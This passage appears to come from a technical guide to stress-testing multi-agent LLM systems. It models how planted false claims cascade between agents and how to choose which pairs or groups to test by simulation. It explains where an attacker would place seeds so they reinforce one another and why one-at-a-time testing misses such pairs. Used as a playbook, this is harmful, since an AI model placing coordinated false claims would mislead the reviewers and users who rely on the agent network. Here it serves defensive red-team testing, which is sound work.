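The greedy algorithm picks C first and then D, which together reach 6 agents. The best pair, A and B, reaches 23. The greedy result is 26 percent of the best, below the 75 percent that diminishing returns would guarantee for two seeds. The guarantee fails because B adds one agent when it is the only seed but 22 when A is already a seed.

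In the independent cascade model, the same network has diminishing returns. If A and B each convince the reviewer with probability 0.5, B alone reaches 1 + 0.5 × 21 = 11.5 agents on average, but adds only 1 + 0.25 × 21 = 6.25 after A. In a linear threshold model with equal weights, B adds 11.5 in both cases, which is the most the guarantee allows.

An engineer who tested the agents one at a time would rate A and B the safest of the four. Xie and colleagues used this design in their hub and worker tests, planting each error in a single agent.

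This kind of reinforcement is realistic. A mistral:7b agent with ten contacts had about a 2 percent chance of having shared a post once two contacts had shared it, and close to a 100 percent chance once all ten had. The last eight contacts therefore added about 12 percentage points each on average, far more than the first two did. The Ising-type model's response is also S-shaped, so its first few adopters can add less than the next ones.

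Reinforcement also changes where an attacker should put the seeds. *Beyond Worst-Case (In)approximability of Nonsubmodular Influence Maximization* (2017) explains that with diminishing returns, seeds weaken each other's effect, so they should generally be spread out. *Don't Be Greedy* (2016) points out that with reinforcement, it can be better to put seeds close together so they can convince the same agents. A list of the most influential individual agents can miss such a group, because the group's influence comes from the contacts its members share.

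No efficient method can find the agents from which failures would spread most in every network. *Think Globally, Act Locally* (2020) reports that, in a network of n agents, it is NP-hard even to get within a factor of about n^(1−ε) of the largest possible spread, for any small positive ε. With 10,000 agents and ε = 0.1, this factor is about 4,000. This is a worst-case result, and the problem may be much easier on networks of real agents.

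In the word game on the unequal network, the median case needs about 260 committed hubs to switch the population. A search that adds one agent at a time and measures how often the population switches would therefore probably detect no effect from any of the first candidates. Ranking agents by their number of contacts would work better here, although it ignores how the seeds interact.

### What to check by full simulation

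In a small team, an engineer can test every pair of agents. Twelve agents form 66 pairs, so testing each pair 20 times takes 1,320 runs. A thousand agents form 499,500 pairs, and the engineer needs a less compute-intensive model to choose which ones to test. A simulation based on measured response functions can do this, provided that it plants both errors in the same run instead of adding up their separate effects.

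The engineer then has to run the chosen sets with the actual agents, messages and roles. A response function measured from the number of adopters doesn't include an agent's memory of what it has already said, or how an error changes as agents rewrite it. Both can determine whether two seeds reinforce each other. The reviewer in the example might not notice that A and B report the same false figure if one gives it in parcels per day and the other in trucks per week.

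These runs should also include the best-connected agents, some tightly linked groups and some random sets of the same size. Without them, the engineer can't tell whether the cascade model found anything that counting each agent's contacts would have missed. The random sets are included because they did better than the best-connected agents in some of the simulations by Kempe and colleagues.

The pair that did worst in the first 20 runs also needs fresh runs, because the worst of 66 noisy results probably overstates the danger. Testing the pair with a new false claim would be a further check, since a pair that spreads a false parcel count may not spread a false delivery date.

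A common-cause failure can also produce several seeds without an attacker. If A and B make the same mistake without influencing each other, the reviewer accepts the false figure. The engineer therefore needs to test groups of agents that share a document, a prompt or a base model, even if each member seems harmless when tested alone.
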